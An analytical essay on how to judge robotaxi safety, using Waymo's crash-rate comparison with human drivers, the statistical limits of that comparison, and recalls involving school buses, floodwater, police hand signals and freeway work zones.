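Suppose a car is either good, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 3, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. If the engineers initially saw a 10% chance that the car was bad, that chance falls to 0.6%. If they started at 50%, it falls only to 5%. The result depends on their initial estimate, so the quality of the earlier tests behind that estimate still matters. The researcher concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove either way.

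### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human average | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
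| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use the standard formula for counts and treat the human figure as exact. This is reasonable for chance variation because the human figures are based on billions of miles, but the intervals do not account for errors in how Waymo built the human baseline.

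The baseline uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. For the "any reported injury" row, it also raises the human figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human figure would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

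Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UN's approval rules instead use a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard, but Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. Waymo would probably still have fewer serious-injury crashes by this standard. If careful drivers had half as many of these crashes per mile as average drivers, they would be expected to have 29 over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo's three would be 90% fewer.

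The reductions differ by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 crashes between vehicles that caused an injury, compared with an expected 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The category does not show whether the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead or was hit from behind. It would include any injuries caused by robotaxis braking when the drivers behind do not expect it, so it could reveal the drawbacks of caution that safety guards also showed in simulation.

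Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026). Waymo's own explanation of its method shows that the comparison covers no freeway driving or snow and does not adjust for the time of day. To match police data, the comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it would not count a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist.

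Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people on board to injure, but this probably explains little of the result. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so one or two deaths would not show whether Waymo's rate differs from theirs. The three serious crashes in the table may include fatal ones.

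Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. The crash reports go to the regulator and the mileage data are public, so outside researchers can rerun the analysis with a different baseline. They cannot easily fill the gaps, because most of the missing information is about human driving.

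### What changes with an update or a new city

Waymo's total combines many software versions. The company defends this as usual practice in vehicle safety research, and it is suitable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected injuries. The total does not show that the newest version is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to assess that.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and each software version stays in use for six weeks. If a version drives those 24 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 0.125 per million miles, which is below the human rate of 0.21. If it also has no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. No version would drive far enough at this pace to show by itself that its death rate is below the human rate, so the company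 has to argue that miles driven by earlier versions still count. That argument is strong if an update only changes the map colour on the passenger's screen, but weak if it changes how the system predicts what other vehicles will do.

Waymo's record in a new city can also be too short to show that it is safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, it had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo's page lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The upper bound on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is higher than the local human rate of 0.22. Its record in Los Angeles, with no serious crashes in 67 million miles, is much better evidence because human drivers would have had about ten.

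Atlanta already has enough data to compare rates of crashes causing any injury. Waymo had 0.81 of these crashes per million miles there, and human drivers had 6.44. Since Waymo's rate was lower in all five areas, a regulator in a sixth city could reasonably expect an improvement too. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so their results don't show how Waymo would perform in a Chicago winter.

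### How a good average can hide a dangerous condition

If one mile in 10,000 passed through some rare condition, such as a flooded street, the fleet would have driven about 27,000 of its 271.3 million miles in it. If the cars injured someone once in every 1,000 of those miles, their injury rate in that condition would be more than 250 times the average human rate. Yet the total would rise by only 27, from 183 injury crashes to 210, and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 80%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

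A crash table also omits dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. Recall filings are often more informative than the crash rate about how a system handles unfamiliar conditions, because the manufacturer has to describe what the car did and what the company changed.

Robotaxi mistakes can also come in clusters, because every car runs the same software. If one car misreads a closed lane, the next may make the same mistake, even where a second human driver would not. Clustering makes the usual confidence intervals, which treat mistakes as independent, too narrow, as it does for repeated drives on one simulated route.

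### School buses and a conflict between two rules

In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

The software also had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The feature began causing this behaviour with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

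The car had recognized the bus and had a rule to stop for it, but the system failed in two ways. It wrongly predicted that the car was blocking someone, and its rules wrongly ranked moving out of the way above waiting for the bus. This ranking did no harm until the new prediction method began to trigger it. An engineer who tested only the rules after the update would have found no difference, because nobody had changed them.

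The filing contains nothing about the layer that checks paths against traffic law. That layer may have had no rule about school buses at the time, or may have received the same wrong prediction.

Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district reported that five incidents happened in November after Waymo's updates. The update took almost two weeks to reach every car, so those five incidents alone would not prove that it failed.

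Later evidence is stronger. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations had occurred after the update. Waymo had said it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. That could be true despite the violations, because human drivers also pass stopped buses. To judge the claim, a regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

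### A flooded road that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that the car "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

The car's perception worked, at least in part, but its response was wrong. Slowing down helps less with floodwater than with a parked van, because the car cannot tell how deep the water is until it is in it. The car should stop even when the danger is fairly unlikely, as it should for a possible pedestrian. The filing includes no probability or depth estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software underestimated the danger or had no instruction to stop on faster roads.

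Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on such roads. This narrows the operational design domain and can protect people within hours, but it leaves the driving software unchanged, so a burst water main on a dry day could still produce the same mistake. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it decided on the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

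### A child behind a parked SUV

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

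No sensor on the car can see through an SUV, so the child's late appearance does not by itself show a failure of perception. The system should be judged on whether the car had already slowed enough for its surroundings. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 3 metres from 20 km/h. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h would therefore hit the child, while one travelling at 20 km/h would stop in time.

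Depending on its speed, the car may have lacked a rule for school traffic, had a rule that was too weak, or driven carefully and still had no safe action left. NHTSA's opening summary does not give enough information to tell which.

### Police officers who replace the usual rules

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars to improve how they respond when police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, the car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

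A human driver who loses sight of an officer normally assumes the officer's last instruction still applies. A system that rebuilds its list of concepts from what it can see at each moment may drop the officer from the list and go back to following the ordinary traffic rules. Waymo did not explain in its public statement whether the software dropped the officer, misread a gesture or lacked a rule for retaining instructions. The company had completed the update on 6 November.

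Another car encountered a rolling road block, in which police vehicles weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. It tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan points out that no posted rule covers this situation. He did not know about the practice either when he first encountered it, but he guessed from the flashing lights that he should stay behind.

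The failure behind the recall looks like a missing rule, or a missing concept for a rule to use. The car may have detected every police vehicle but had no category for a group of them closing the road. An engineer can now add that category. It is harder to respond sensibly to improvised arrangements that nobody has listed, and Waymo uses its vision-language model for this. Waymo cites an officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of this use, so the recall shows that such a model did not solve the problem by itself.

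### Work zones and a fix that did not hold

Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, but its work-zone failures on freeways are relevant to city streets, where cones and temporary signs also override the map. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

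The Phoenix events were failures of perception. Waymo said the Bay Area cars had failed to recognize the work zone "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause is an error in the system's priorities, as with the school buses. Waymo did not specify in the filing which cause applied to which car. The seven entries in one day also show how a shared fault produces a cluster.

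To address both causes, Waymo improved the recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. By the end of June, every driverless car had the new software, and Waymo had resumed freeway trips. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None of these eleven events caused a collision or an injury. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but Rivers reports that its only remedy at that point was to keep them off freeways.

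Eleven events after the update show that the remedy was insufficient, though it may have had some effect. The fleet was growing, and the filings do not give the number of work zones it passed, so the rate per work zone may have fallen. Before resuming, Waymo could have set a limit on entries per thousand closed lanes and tested the cars against layouts that its engineers had not used to develop the fix.

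The June remedy also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a work zone. That fallback suits a single car in difficulty, but it failed in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when too many cars sent requests for help at once. Seven cars in closed lanes on one day are far fewer, but a fleet several times larger could put the same strain on its remote staff after a night of unannounced road closures.
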